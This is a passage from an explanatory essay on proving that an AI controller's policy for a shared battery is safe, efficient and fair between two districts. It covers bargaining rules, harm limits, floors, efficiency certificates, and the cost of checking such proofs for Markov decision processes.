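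*Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) argues that machine-learning methods for spreading a model's errors fairly among groups of people each implicitly pick a bargaining solution for those groups. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), for example, minimises the loss of the group that does worst. The nearest equivalent for the battery is to maximise the smaller of the two gains, which gives (4, 4). Another method, minimax regret, minimises the largest shortfall from the most each group could have gained. A could gain at most 12 and B at most 6, so this method picks (8, 2), where each district falls short by 4. Nash's rule picks (6, 3). An engineer who writes one of these outcomes into the specification as a pair of floors is deciding whether B receives 2, 3 or 4.

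The effect of a floor also depends on how the bargaining rule uses it. Suppose the districts guarantee B at least 2. If they apply Nash's rule with the disagreement point still at (0, 0), the guarantee changes nothing, because B already receives 3 under the bargain (6, 3). If they treat the guarantee as what B gets without an agreement, the disagreement point moves to (0, 2) and the bargain becomes (4, 4).

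*Paid with Models* (2024) describes the second effect in a different setting, where several organisations train a shared model and a coordinator sets the terms. The coordinator may promise each participant a surplus over what it would get by training alone. Like a better fallback, this promise increases the participants' bargaining power and reduces the contribution the coordinator can ask of them. The shared model is then less accurate than the best one the coordinator could have obtained. On the battery's sloping edge, by contrast, one district's guarantee reduces the other's income.

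### Guaranteeing that nobody loses

The parties could avoid much of this argument by guaranteeing only that nobody ends up worse off. Bargaining theorists call an outcome *individually rational* if it gives every party at least what it would get at the disagreement point. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026), which trains an AI model to propose Nash bargains, points out that the usual tests of fairness between groups do not ensure this. For example, an outcome can satisfy demographic parity (equal rates of favourable decisions across groups) and still give a party less than it would get at the disagreement point.

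"Worse off" needs a baseline. davidad's suggested guarantee, that everyone has the resources for at least their previous standard of living, compares people with their own past. The harm formula in the founding thesis compares them with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. Suppose a nearby power station closes and each district's energy bills rise by £2 million a year. The battery must then earn each district at least £2 million a year to maintain its previous standard of living, but need not earn anything to leave it no worse off than if the battery had stood idle. If bills fall by £2 million a year instead, a guarantee based on the past would let the AI leave each district up to £2 million a year worse off than if the battery had stood idle.

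A guarantee based on the past therefore partly insures against events the AI did not cause, and it may be impossible to keep. If the closure raised each district's bills by £5 million, the floors would be (5, 5), and no safe policy would reach them. A guarantee relative to doing nothing can always be kept, since Idle meets it.

The outside option can be higher than either baseline. If district A could earn 4 by building its own battery, a floor of zero would protect it from losing money, but it would take a floor of 4 to give it a reason to stay in the scheme.

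A guarantee to a district does not protect each household in it. District A's gain of 6 under the even mix is a total, so a thousand households could each lose £1,000 while the rest of the district gains £7 million. A proof that no household loses would rule this out, but for a town of 100,000 households it would need 100,000 floors, or one formula that covers every household.

None of these guarantees limits waste by much. They are easier to agree on than floors of (6, 3) because they settle less and leave the rest to the selector.

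### Negotiating the thresholds

A proof that a system meets a limit does not show that the affected people accepted the limit. If the battery's operator had chosen a limit of 0.02 instead of 0.001, Reckless would have passed, with a valid certificate for each district. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that this is a general weakness of AI safety claims. Nuclear energy and some other industries have a history of public decisions about how much risk to tolerate. Society has reached no such agreement about AI, so developers can use the vocabulary of safety engineering to describe systems that meet thresholds the developers set themselves.

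Several researchers have therefore proposed procedures for the parties to set the thresholds together. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) uses social choice theory and models each stakeholder as having minimum requirements that a system must meet before they approve it. For example, people affected by software that filters job applications might consent only if its bias is low enough. The stakeholders could vote on a few measures to regulate, using a method for electing committees that can give each affected group fair representation. They could then set the threshold for each measure at the median of their proposals.

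The median is useful because extreme proposals barely move it. If three stakeholders propose harm limits of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, the median is 0.001. If the third raises their proposal to 0.5, the median is unchanged, while the average jumps from 0.0037 to 0.167. But the stakeholder who asked for 0.0001 must accept a limit ten times higher, and the certificate they receive covers the group's limit rather than their own.

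A median suits a harm limit because the same limit applies to everyone, but it works badly for floors because each party wants its own to be high. Suppose three districts have £12 million to share, and each proposes a floor of £12 million for itself and zero for the others. Each district's floor then has one proposal of £12 million and two of zero, so all three medians are zero. The procedure treats the districts equally but leaves the whole division to the selector. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* describes the joint choice of measures and thresholds, ideally with guarantees of fairness, as an open problem, and reports no known earlier work on it. It also recommends a separate authorisation for each use of a system, since people may accept a limit in one setting and reject it in another.

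*Bargaining Over Bias*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, lets the parties bargain over three numbers at once: a threshold for unfairness, a weight on harm, and an accuracy budget. The paper reports that system designers almost always set such numbers alone. It compares four negotiating procedures and proposes a hybrid that narrows the range with medians and then applies Nash bargaining. In simulations with 20 artificial stakeholders over 150 rounds, the hybrid always reached agreement, while a unanimity rule never did. The hybrid's total welfare was 4.06, versus 2.54 for Nash bargaining alone.

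The failure of unanimity is a useful warning for any scheme that gives each party a veto over the specification. The welfare figures are weaker evidence. Welfare here means the sum of the stakeholders' satisfaction with the agreed numbers, while Nash's rule maximises the product of their gains, so another procedure's higher sum is unsurprising. For the battery, All-to-A beats the Nash bargain by 12 to 9 on the sum but leaves district B with nothing. The measure also leaves out how the resulting AI system treats people. The paper's case for auditability is more convincing, because anyone with the submitted numbers can recompute a median, though this would not reveal whether a stakeholder had exaggerated.

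Requiring unanimous approval is more practical when the parties may mix policies. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) observes that approval processes ask people whether a proposed deployment is acceptable, and rarely ask them for a complete utility function. It studies how to find a choice that everybody accepts, or certify that there is none, given a menu of deployments and stakeholders who answer only "accept" or "reject". The choice can be a mixture of deployments. For instance, a high-performing but riskier model might handle 90% of requests and a more robust one the other 10%, and the combined risk might satisfy everyone when neither model would alone.

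In the battery example, suppose district A will accept a gain of 5 or more and B a gain of 2 or more. None of the four safe policies satisfies both, but the even mix does. Yes-or-no questions are enough to find each district's floor, the smallest gain it will accept. B's floor lies between 0 and 6, and each honest answer to a well-chosen question halves the remaining range, so ten questions locate it to within about £6,000.

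When the AI chooses between policies at random, a proven floor on a party's expected gain can still allow years in which that party gains nothing. If the AI tosses one coin at the start of the year to choose between All-to-A and All-to-B, district B's expected gain is 3, but half the time it gets nothing. If the AI instead tosses a new coin every day and the days are equally valuable, B's gain for the year will usually be between 2.7 and 3.3. A proof that B's expected gain is at least 3 holds in both cases. A district that needs the money every year should ask for a proof that limits the probability of a bad year.

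Unanimous approval doesn't prevent waste either. The mixtures that meet the floors of 5 and 2 form a triangle with corners at (5, 2), (8, 2) and (5, 3.5), and a search for an acceptable mixture may stop anywhere in it. If it stops at (5, 2), both districts approve, and district A misses out on £3 million a year that it could have had at no cost to B, because nobody offered it (8, 2).

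## What a certificate of efficiency or of a bargain establishes

A harm proof is about one policy, but an efficiency certificate has to rule out every better policy, including those nobody has thought of. Write Π for the set of allowed policies. Suppose for now that the world model gives each policy's payoffs exactly, as the table for the battery does. A policy π in Π is efficient if:

there is no π′ in Π with u_i(π′) ≥ u_i(π) for every party *i* and u_j(π′) > u_j(π) for at least one party *j*

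An efficiency certificate for a policy π claims that no policy in the allowed set Π dominates π. A record of the policies that the AI tried and rejected cannot establish this unless it covers all of Π, because a single untried policy could dominate π. The proof needs an upper limit on what any allowed policy can achieve.

That limit can take the form of a single inequality. Give each party a positive weight w_i, and find a number *c* such that, for every π′ in Π:

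w₁u₁(π′) + … + w_n u_n(π′) ≤ c

If π's weighted sum equals *c*, π is efficient. A policy that dominated π would give somebody more and nobody less, so its weighted sum would exceed *c*, which is impossible. This argument requires every weight to be positive. If district B's weight were zero, a policy worth (12, 0) would reach the limit of 12 even if another allowed policy, worth (12, 1), dominated it.

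### The inequality for the battery

For the battery, the weights are 1 and 2, because on the sloping edge of the triangle each extra million for B costs A two million. The inequality is:

u_A + 2u_B ≤ 12

The left-hand side is 0 at the corner (0, 0) and 12 at both (12, 0) and (0, 6). Every other point in the triangle is an average of the corners, so the left-hand side there is an average of 0, 12 and 12 and can't exceed 12. Like the odd loop in Mehlhorn's two-colour example, this one short inequality rules out every possibility at once.

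Some allowed policies use Reckless occasionally, and the certificate must cover them without relying on a picture of the triangle. It can do so by putting a price on harm. For each of the five basic policies, the weighted gain is at most 12,000 times the harm to each district:

| Policy | u_A + 2u_B | 12,000 × harm |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 |
| Wasteful | 9 | 12 |
| All-to-A | 12 | 12 |
| All-to-B | 12 | 12 |
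| Reckless | 40 | 240 |

Mixing policies averages both columns, so the same relation holds for every mixture. An allowed mixture has a harm of at most 0.001, so 12,000 times its harm is at most 12. A checker needs only the five comparisons and the harm limit.

The price also gives an upper bound on the weighted gain under other harm limits. If the districts halved the harm limit to 0.0005, the weighted gain could be at most 6. The bound is less informative for looser limits. At a harm limit of 0.002, the bound of 24 is valid, but the best available mixture reaches only about 13.5.

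Every policy that scores 12 is efficient, including All-to-A, All-to-B, the even mix and the equal split at (4, 4). The flawed bargain at (6, 2) scores 10, so nobody can certify it.

When the AI may randomise over a finite number of basic policies, every efficient policy has weights that certify it. Without randomisation, suitable weights may not exist. For example, Wasteful is efficient among the four safe basic policies, but B's weight must be at least three times A's for Wasteful to score as high as All-to-A, and A's weight must be at least as large as B's for it to score as high as All-to-B. No suitable weights meet both conditions, so a proof that Wasteful is efficient would have to compare it with each alternative separately.

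### Certifying the Nash bargain

Dividing the battery's inequality by 6 gives a certificate for Nash's rule:

u_A/6 + u_B/3 ≤ 2

Each term is a rival policy's gain for one district divided by the even mix's gain for that district, so the even mix scores 1 + 1 = 2. By the inequality, the two ratios average at most 1 for any allowed policy, and two non-negative numbers with an average of at most 1 have a product of at most 1. So u_A/6 × u_B/3 ≤ 1, or u_A × u_B ≤ 18. The product reaches 18 only when both ratios equal 1, so (6, 3) is the only pair of gains that can result from Nash's rule.

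The weights 1/6 and 1/3 are the proportional increases in the product from giving each district another million. At (6, 3), another million for A would raise the product from 18 to 21, which is a sixth more, and another million for B would raise it to 24, which is a third more. Moving along the edge gives A two million for every million B loses, and 2/6 − 1/3 = 0, so a small trade in either direction gains nothing. At (4, 4) both weights are 1/4, and the same trade raises the product because 2/4 − 1/4 is positive. The corresponding inequality, u_A/4 + u_B/4 ≤ 2, fails because All-to-A makes the left side 3.

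For *n* parties with disagreement point d, the condition is that, for every π′ in Π:

(u₁(π′) − d₁)/(u₁(π) − d₁) + … + (u_n(π′) − d_n)/(u_n(π) − d_n) ≤ n

If district A had a fallback worth 4, the certificate for the bargain at (8, 2) would be (u_A − 4)/4 + u_B/2 ≤ 2, which rearranges to u_A + 2u_B ≤ 12. Both bargains depend on the same upper limit, and the fallback enters only in the last arithmetic step. If A overstated its fallback, the checker would still accept the certificate.

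The inequality comes from the original proof of Nash's theorem. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, rescales the parties' utilities so that the point with the largest product is (1, 1), and shows that no available point has u₁ + u₂ greater than 2. If one did, the parties could mix it with (1, 1), and a mixture close enough to (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The argument depends on randomisation, because the mixture might not be available without it.

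Nash's own example shows how much such a certificate can cover. Bill and Jack may barter nine goods, and each good has a known value to each of them:

| Good | Owner | Value to Bill | Value to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
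| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack the book, whip, ball and bat, and Jack gives Bill the pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 20 − 8 = 12 and Jack gains 9 − 4 = 5. The certificate is u_Bill/12 + u_Jack/5 ≤ 2, or, after multiplying by 60, 5u_Bill + 12u_Jack ≤ 120.

Each good can be checked separately. Handing over the book adds 12 × 4 − 5 × 2 = 38 to the weighted sum. The whip adds 14, the ball 2, the bat 14, the pen 38, the toy 8 and the knife 6. Handing over the box would subtract 8, and the hat 14. The largest possible total is 120, which comes from handing over exactly the seven goods with positive numbers. These nine calculations therefore prove that none of the 512 possible trades, and no lottery over them, has a larger product of gains.

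### Efficient policies can be unfair or unsafe

All-to-A is efficient, so an efficiency certificate for it is valid even though district B receives nothing. Such a certificate rules out waste but not unfairness. A bargaining certificate restricts how the parties share the gains, but only according to the rule it is based on. Nash's rule gives (6, 3), a rule that requires equal gains gives (4, 4), and a rule that maximises the total gives (12, 0).

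Each of these outcomes has a short certificate. For (4, 4), the checker confirms that the gains are equal and that u_A + 2u_B equals 12. For (12, 0), it confirms that u_A + u_B ≤ 12 at the corners of the triangle, where the sum is 0, 12 and 6. davidad's plan doesn't specify a rule, so any of the three would fit it.

Reckless, at (20, 10), gives both districts more than any safe policy does. If Π contained all five basic policies and their mixtures, Reckless would be the only efficient one. A simple certificate would show that no policy gives A more than 20 or B more than 10, and that Reckless reaches both limits. Reckless would also be the Nash bargain, with a product of 200.

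Efficiency therefore does not imply safety. Each certificate has to define the set Π it covers, and that definition has to include the harm limits. The parties need to read the definition as carefully as the limits themselves. Π can also be too small. If it contained only Idle, Wasteful and mixtures of the two, Wasteful would be both efficient and the Nash bargain.

### Proving that floors conflict

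The same upper limit is useful to people who only want floors. Suppose district A demands at least 8 and district B at least 3. Any policy that met both floors would have a weighted gain of at least 8 + 2 × 3 = 14, but no allowed policy can exceed 12, so the floors conflict. To resolve the conflict, the districts have to give up 2 in weighted gain, for example by lowering A's floor to 6 or B's to 2.

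Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz (2024), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, give a general method for proving either that a system can meet a set of floors or that the floors conflict. A Markov decision process models a system as a set of states, where each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. For example, they ask whether some policy can give a system at least a 90% chance of success while keeping the chance of an error to 20% or less.

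If some policy meets the requirements, the certificate lists how often the system is expected to take each action in each state. Anyone can check these values against a set of linear inequalities and use them to construct such a policy.

If the answer is no, the certificate consists of a weight for each requirement and a number for each state. Each number is meant to be an upper limit on the weighted total that any policy could achieve from that state. To confirm this, the checker computes, for each action in each state, the weighted chance that the action reaches a goal at once, plus the average of the numbers at the states it may lead to otherwise. The result must not exceed the state's number. If every action passes, the number at the starting state is a true upper limit. If that number is below the weighted total of the floors, no policy can meet them all. For the battery, the weights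 are 1 and 2, the number at the starting state is 12, and the weighted total of the floors is 14.

Farkas' lemma, a classical result in linear algebra, guarantees that there is either a certificate that the floors are achievable or a certificate that they conflict. The algorithm looks for the first and, if there is none, computes the second. The same approach covers requirements on long-run average reward, which would suit the battery's income.

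Baier, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, extend the method to requirements about runs that never end, such as visiting a state infinitely often. They prove that a claim of either kind is true exactly when a certificate for it exists. They were motivated partly by bugs that researchers have found in the model-checking programs that answer such questions.

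A tool that proves conflicts between floors can also prove efficiency. The even mix is efficient exactly when nobody can raise one of its floors without lowering the other. For any increase δ above zero, floors of (6 + δ, 3) require a weighted gain of 12 + δ, and floors of (6, 3 + δ) require 12 + 2δ. Both exceed 12, so both pairs conflict. If a framework can already explain why floors are impossible, requiring efficiency would not add an entirely new kind of proof.

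### Measuring the gap

When a policy's weighted gain falls short of the upper limit, the difference bounds how much more the parties could gain. Wasteful has a weighted gain of 9, and the limit is 12. An allowed policy that gave each district *t* more than Wasteful does would have a weighted gain of 9 + 3*t*, so *t* is at most 1. If both districts gained equally, each could therefore gain at most another £1 million a year. The equal split at (4, 4) achieves this, so the bound is exact.

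The same calculation bounds other improvements. Compared with Wasteful, A could receive at most 3 more without reducing B's gain, and B could receive at most 1.5 more without reducing A's. Wasteful's product of gains is 9, half the proved maximum of 18. Each of these numbers is a valid optimality gap, so the districts would need to agree on which to report.

The AI doesn't need the best possible upper limit to report a gap. Suppose it can prove only that u_A + 2u_B ≤ 13. This weaker inequality doesn't certify the even mix as efficient, but it shows that no policy could give both districts more than about £333,000 a year extra each, when the true figure is zero. A loose upper limit can only overstate the waste, so a party that relies on the proved gap errs on the side of caution.

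Baier and colleagues describe fixed-point certificates, which give certified bounds on the best probability or expected reward that any policy can achieve. Each certificate handles one objective, so the districts could combine their gains into a single reward, counting each of B's pounds twice, and use a certificate to bound it.

### Weaker guarantees

The parties might accept something easier to prove than exact efficiency, such as a gap below an agreed tolerance. If the tolerance is £750,000 a year for each district, Wasteful fails, but the flawed bargain at (6, 2) passes because its gap is about £667,000. All-to-A also passes because it has no gap.

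A tolerance works less well for a bargain, because the product of gains barely changes near its maximum. Suppose the districts accept any policy with a product of at least 17, which is within 6% of the maximum. The selector could then give A anything from about 4.6 to 7.4, while B's gain falls from about 3.7 to 2.3, a difference of £1.4 million a year for B. If the districts care about their shares, they should set the tolerance on each district's gain instead.

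Another weaker guarantee covers a named list of policies. The flawed bargain is the true Nash bargain among mixtures of Idle, Wasteful and All-to-A, and its certificate is u_A/6 + u_B/2 ≤ 2. Idle scores 0, and Wasteful and All-to-A both score 2. The proof is correct for these three policies but provides no evidence about a fourth. All-to-B scores 3, so adding it to the list invalidates the certificate. The guarantee would be more useful if each district could add policies, since district B has a good reason to look for All-to-B.

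A *process proof* shows that an agreed selection program ran correctly on recorded inputs. If the program and its inputs are public, anyone can check the result by running the program again. An operator living in district A therefore could not replace the program's output with All-to-A without detection. The proof does not show that the program selects good plans, since a program that always returned Idle would also pass.

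A proof that the program *always* returns a Nash bargain would close this gap. But such a program would still have to do the difficult part, which is to search all of Π or establish an upper limit.

Process proofs can also establish that a random draw came out as reported, which optimality certificates cannot. The even mix is a lottery, so on any given day the battery runs either All-to-A or All-to-B. A certificate for the mix shows that the odds should be even, but not that today's draw really favoured district A. District B needs separate evidence of that, such as the public random numbers that davidad suggests. A bargain that relies on randomisation therefore needs both a bargaining certificate and a process proof.

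| Guarantee | Even mix (6, 3) | Flawed bargain (6, 2) | All-to-A (12, 0) | Wasteful (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm limits and floors of zero | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| No better policy among mixtures of Idle, Wasteful and All-to-A | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Gap of at most 0.75 for each district | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Efficiency | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
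| Nash bargain | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Process proof | If the agreed program chose it | If the agreed program chose it | If the agreed program chose it | If the agreed program chose it |

### Which rule to certify

A bargaining certificate takes the rule as given. Economists compare rules by listing conditions, called axioms, that a good rule should meet, and proving which rules meet them. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) surveys the results.

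Nash's rule is the only one that meets the following four axioms. It always picks an efficient outcome. It treats parties in identical positions alike. Its choice does not depend on the units in which the parties state their benefits. Its choice also stays the same when other options are removed, which Kıbrıs calls contraction independence.

Economists have disputed the last axiom most. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, keep the first three axioms and replace the fourth with monotonicity, which requires that if the set of options grows and the best outcome the other parties could hope for stays the same, the remaining party does no worse. They prove that these four axioms lead to a different unique rule, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get and makes that fraction as large as possible.

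For the battery, both rules give (6, 3), half of A's maximum of 12 and half of B's maximum of 6. Rachmilevitch notes in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* that all rules that meet the three shared axioms have a common property on triangles, so here both must give the midpoint of the sloping edge. If B counts its gains in half-millions, the triangle becomes symmetric, with corners at (12, 0) and (0, 12). The districts must then receive equal numbers, (6, 6), and B's 6 half-millions are £3 million.

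The two rules give different results if a regulator caps A's gain at 8. Nash's rule still gives (6, 3), because the cap removes only outcomes the districts would not have chosen. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now compares the gains with maxima of 8 and 6, and gives (4.8, 3.6), which is 60% of each maximum. District A could argue that the cap should make no difference because it never asked for more than 8, while District B could argue that A should expect less because its maximum gain has fallen by a third.

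Monotonicity matters when a system improves. In another shared battery example, the best outcomes run in straight lines from (0, 6) to (6, 4.5) and then to (8, 0), and both rules pick (6, 4.5). If an upgrade extends the first line to (8, 4), B can have more than before whenever A receives between 6 and 8. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule stays at (6, 4.5), but Nash's rule moves to (8, 4). Under Nash's rule, the upgrade would therefore make district B lose half a million pounds a year, giving it a reason to oppose the upgrade.

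The equal-gains rule never makes anyone worse off when the options grow, but it depends on the units. If B counts in half-millions, the rule picks (6, 6), and B's gain falls from £4 million to £3 million. This dependence matters little when both districts measure their gains in pounds, but a lot when one party's benefit is money and the other's is shorter hospital waiting times. Maximising the total also depends on the units. If B counts in half-millions, every point on the sloping edge ties for the highest total.

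| Rule | Original battery | A capped at 8 | Independent of units? | Unaffected by losing unchosen options? | Can a party lose when the options grow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (6, 3) | (6, 3) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (6, 3) | (4.8, 3.6) | Yes | No | Only if another party's best outcome improves |
| Equal gains | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | No | Yes | No |
| Largest total | (12, 0) | (8, 2) | No | Yes | Yes |

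No rule that meets the three shared axioms can also meet both contraction independence and monotonicity, because each of those conditions singles out a different rule. A checker could verify the theorems, but they do not show which condition the districts should prefer. Kıbrıs likewise says that different negotiations may call for different axioms. ARIA's October 2024 call for proposals also left the choice of rule open.

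Naming "Nash's rule" may not be specific enough either. A weighted version drops the equal-treatment axiom and raises each party's gain to a power that represents its bargaining strength. If A's strength is two-thirds and B's is one-third, the weighted rule picks (8, 2). With five-sixths and one-sixth, it picks (10, 1). Every efficient outcome in which both districts gain something is the weighted Nash bargain for some pair of strengths. If the selector may set the strengths after seeing the policies, a bargaining certificate proves little more than efficiency.

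Kıbrıs describes a procedure that the economist Eric van Damme analysed, in which the parties bargain over the rule itself. Each party names a rule. If the rules select different outcomes, the procedure removes every outcome that gives a party more than its own rule selected for it, and then applies both rules again to the remaining outcomes.

With A's gain capped at 8, suppose A names Nash's rule and B names Kalai–Smorodinsky. A asks for 6 and B for 3.6. After the first cut, Nash's rule still gives (6, 3), but Kalai–Smorodinsky gives B only about 3.27. After the second cut, it gives B about 3.13, and B's claim keeps shrinking towards 3. Van Damme proved that, for a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both parties to name Nash's rule.

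This argument supports Nash's rule as a default but is not decisive. The procedure works by deleting options, and Nash's rule is designed so that removing unchosen options does not change the outcome. A district that rejects this property, called contraction independence, has little reason to accept a procedure that favors rules that have it.

All these rules are also limited because they depend only on the parties' payoffs. If district A had paid three-quarters of the battery's cost, but the gains and the disagreement point were unchanged, every rule in the table would give the same answer. Districts that want the investment to count would have to include it in the disagreement point or the bargaining strengths before the AI starts looking for a certificate.

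## The cost of proving that no better policy exists

The battery's efficiency certificate takes five comparisons because the battery has only five basic policies. A real controller decides again every few minutes, so it has far more policies than anyone could list. If a model has a million states and 100 actions in each, the number of ways to assign an action to every state has about two million digits. An efficiency certificate has to cover all of them. This takes an impractical amount of computation in some cases but not in others, depending mostly on what the controller can observe and whether it can randomise.

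### When the controller sees everything

Proving that no better policy exists is easiest for a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, in which the controller always knows the current state. For the battery, a state might record the charge, the date and hour, and the demand in each district.

To prove what a fixed policy gives district A over a year, the AI assigns each state a number, A's expected gain from there onwards. The checker confirms that each number agrees with the gain in the next step plus the average of the numbers at the states that may follow. This takes one inequality per state for each party, or 2 million for a million states and two districts.

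The AI can build an efficiency certificate from the same weights and state-by-state upper limits as a proof that floors conflict. The checker tests each action against the limit at its state, so it never has to consider whole policies. This takes one inequality per state and action, or 100 million for a million states with 100 actions each. The harm limits add a penalty for harm to each inequality without adding more inequalities. The certificate's length doesn't depend on the number of actions.

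So the extra checking takes about 50 times as much computation as the constraint proofs, which is modest for a computer. The AI must also find the numbers. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) measured the computation needed for both finding and checking, for a single objective. They altered Storm, a program that verifies Markov decision processes, to also produce certificates that prove a lower and an upper bound on the best value any policy can achieve. The two bounds differ by at most one part in a million. On the battery's weighted gain of £12 million, that would leave a gap of up to about £12 a year.

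Producing a certificate typically took up to twice as long as ordinary verification when using exact arithmetic, and 1.5 to 4 times as long when using rounded numbers. Storm usually finished within a minute on models of up to 100,000 states and usually reached the 15-minute time limit on models above ten million. Chatterjee and colleagues also wrote a separate certificate checker and proved it correct. It took a few seconds for about 100,000 states and usually under 30 seconds for about a million. In their tests, rounding errors invalidated many certificates from the standard approximate method, and checking certificates helped them find bugs in their own code.

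None of the benchmarks has close to 100 actions in every state. If a typical model has about three actions per state, the same checker would need roughly 15 minutes for 100 million inequalities. This estimate is crude, and the computer might run out of memory first.

Upper limits are in one respect simpler to prove than floors. Chatterjee and colleagues need only one number per state to limit every policy's probability of reaching a goal, but two to show that some policy achieves at least a given probability. If the battery had a standby state that it could never leave, a faulty proof could claim that the battery in standby will eventually supply the hospital with probability 1. Standby's only successor is itself, so the claimed probability would match its successor's. The second number, which counts steps to the goal, rules this out because standby would have to be one step further from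 the goal than itself. The same mistake in an upper limit would only overstate what policies can achieve, so the limit would still hold.

### Several parties at once

The weights combine several objectives into one, but they have to be found first. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) showed that this need not take much computation. Given a target probability for each of several goals, its algorithm decides whether some policy meets all the targets and, if so, produces one. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the model, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of that size.

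Computing the whole frontier of efficient outcomes can take much longer. Etessami and colleagues construct models with *n* states and only two goals whose frontier has *n*^(*c* log *n*) corners for some constant *c* > 0, which grows faster than any polynomial in *n*. The districts can certify one point on the frontier without computing all of it, and they can compute an approximate frontier in polynomial time. With a tolerance of 1%, if some policy gives the districts success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the approximate frontier includes a policy that gives them at least 0.594 and 0.297.

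Baier and colleagues measured how long it takes to compute the certificates for floors and conflicts. Their 2024 experiments include these four models of standard problems in computing:

| Model | States | State–action pairs | Seconds to certify that some policy meets every requirement | Seconds to certify a claim about every policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared coin | 656 | 976 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
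| Firewire network protocol | 14,727 | 24,229 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Dining philosophers, three | 956 | 2,694 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Dining philosophers, four | 9,440 | 35,464 | 0.61 | 1.28 |

Proving a claim about every policy took up to 19 times as long as searching for one good policy, but never more than two seconds in the experiments. Building the model was usually slower than finding the certificate. The experiments are small, though, and the search they use for comparison is itself more work than checking a policy that has already been supplied.

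Explaining a result can take much longer than proving it. Baier and colleagues also searched each model for the smallest part that is enough to establish the result, which a person might want to inspect. For the Firewire model, every search for the smallest part that shows some policy meets the requirements hit the five-minute limit, although computing the certificate took less than a tenth of a second.

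### When choices and goals multiply

Suppose the battery controller also switches 20 devices on or off. It then has about a million (2²⁰) joint actions in each state. The fixed policy takes only one of them, so the constraint proofs still need 2 million inequalities, but the efficiency certificate needs about 10¹². At the speed estimated above, checking them would take one computer about four months. A thousand computers could do it in about three hours, because they can check the inequalities separately.

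The structure of the problem often makes a shorter check possible. If each device contributes separately to the weighted gain, both immediately and through later states, the checker can find the better setting for each device, on or off, and add up the gains. That takes about 40 small sums per state instead of a million comparisons, just as nine sums covered 512 trades in Nash's barter example. If the devices share a cable with limited capacity, they no longer contribute separately. The AI could then add a penalty for using the cable's capacity, as the battery's certificate does for harm. The resulting upper limit is valid but may be too loose to prove efficiency.

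Goals that depend on past events can also multiply the work. Suppose each of 20 villages wants the battery to send it an emergency charge at least once a month. The best action may depend on which villages have already had theirs, and there are about a million possible records. Baier and colleagues' 2024 method adds such a record to every state, so a million states would become about 10¹². A constraint proof for one village has to track only whether that village has had its charge and whatever memory the policy uses. Financial gains don't cause this problem, because the certificate can add them up as they arrive.

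Both types of proof can become infeasible when a system has too many states. Engineers usually describe a system by its components, and 24 on/off components give about 17 million combinations, beyond the point where Storm usually ran out of time. Methods that avoid listing the states, such as barrier certificates, may still prove harm limits for such a system. An efficiency certificate needs a similar method for its upper limit and another for the lower limit on what the chosen policy achieves.

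### When the controller sees only part of the state

Real controllers rarely observe the full state. The battery's sensors may report its voltage but not that a cell is about to fail. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, the controller has to act on its history of readings.

Proofs about a fixed policy are still manageable if the policy is a *finite controller*, a program with a fixed amount of memory. Pairing each state of the world with each state of the program's memory gives a Markov chain, which moves between states with known probabilities and with no choices left open. With a million world states and ten memory states, the chain has 10 million states, and the two districts' proofs need 20 million inequalities. A computer can find numbers that satisfy them by solving linear equations, which takes polynomial time.

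Finding out whether a better policy exists may be impossible. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* credits Madani and colleagues with proving in 1999 that policy existence is undecidable for these systems under all the main ways of valuing outcomes over an unlimited future. This means no algorithm can always tell whether some policy beats a given threshold.

The same obstacle applies to efficiency, even with one party. Given any partially observed system and a threshold of a 70% chance of success, we can add an opening move that ends the run at once and succeeds 70% of the time. The policy that makes this move is efficient exactly when no other policy has a better chance than 70%. A program that could always test efficiency could therefore always determine whether some policy beats the threshold, which no program can do.

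It follows that some efficient policies have no certificate. If a policy can beat 70%, it does so within some finite time, so a computer that tries longer and longer plans will eventually find one that works. If a certificate existed whenever no policy beats 70%, a second computer could find it by checking every possible certificate. One of the two computers would always finish, which would contradict the undecidability result. In the fully observed systems that Baier and colleagues study, by contrast, every true claim of this type has a certificate.

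An end date removes the undecidability, because only finitely many plans remain, but it may not make the proof practical. If the battery's controller gets one of four readings every hour and then chooses one of five actions, more than 10³⁰ histories are possible in a single day. A certificate that gave each history its own number would be far too long to write down.

The districts could instead allow only controllers with limited memory, but there are about 10²⁷ ways to write a controller with ten memory settings, two possible readings and five actions, not counting those that randomise. The proof would also not cover controllers with eleven memory settings.

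An upper limit on performance is much easier to prove for a controller that sees the whole state. Such a controller can do anything the real one can, so its limit also applies to the real one, though it may be loose. Suppose demand surges each evening in one of two districts, with equal probability, and the controller must choose which to supply. Choosing the right district earns £6,000 and the wrong one £2,000. A controller that can't see the surge coming earns at most £4,000 on average. The limit for a controller that sees everything is £6,000, so the proved gap is £2,000 an evening even if the real controller earns the most it can.

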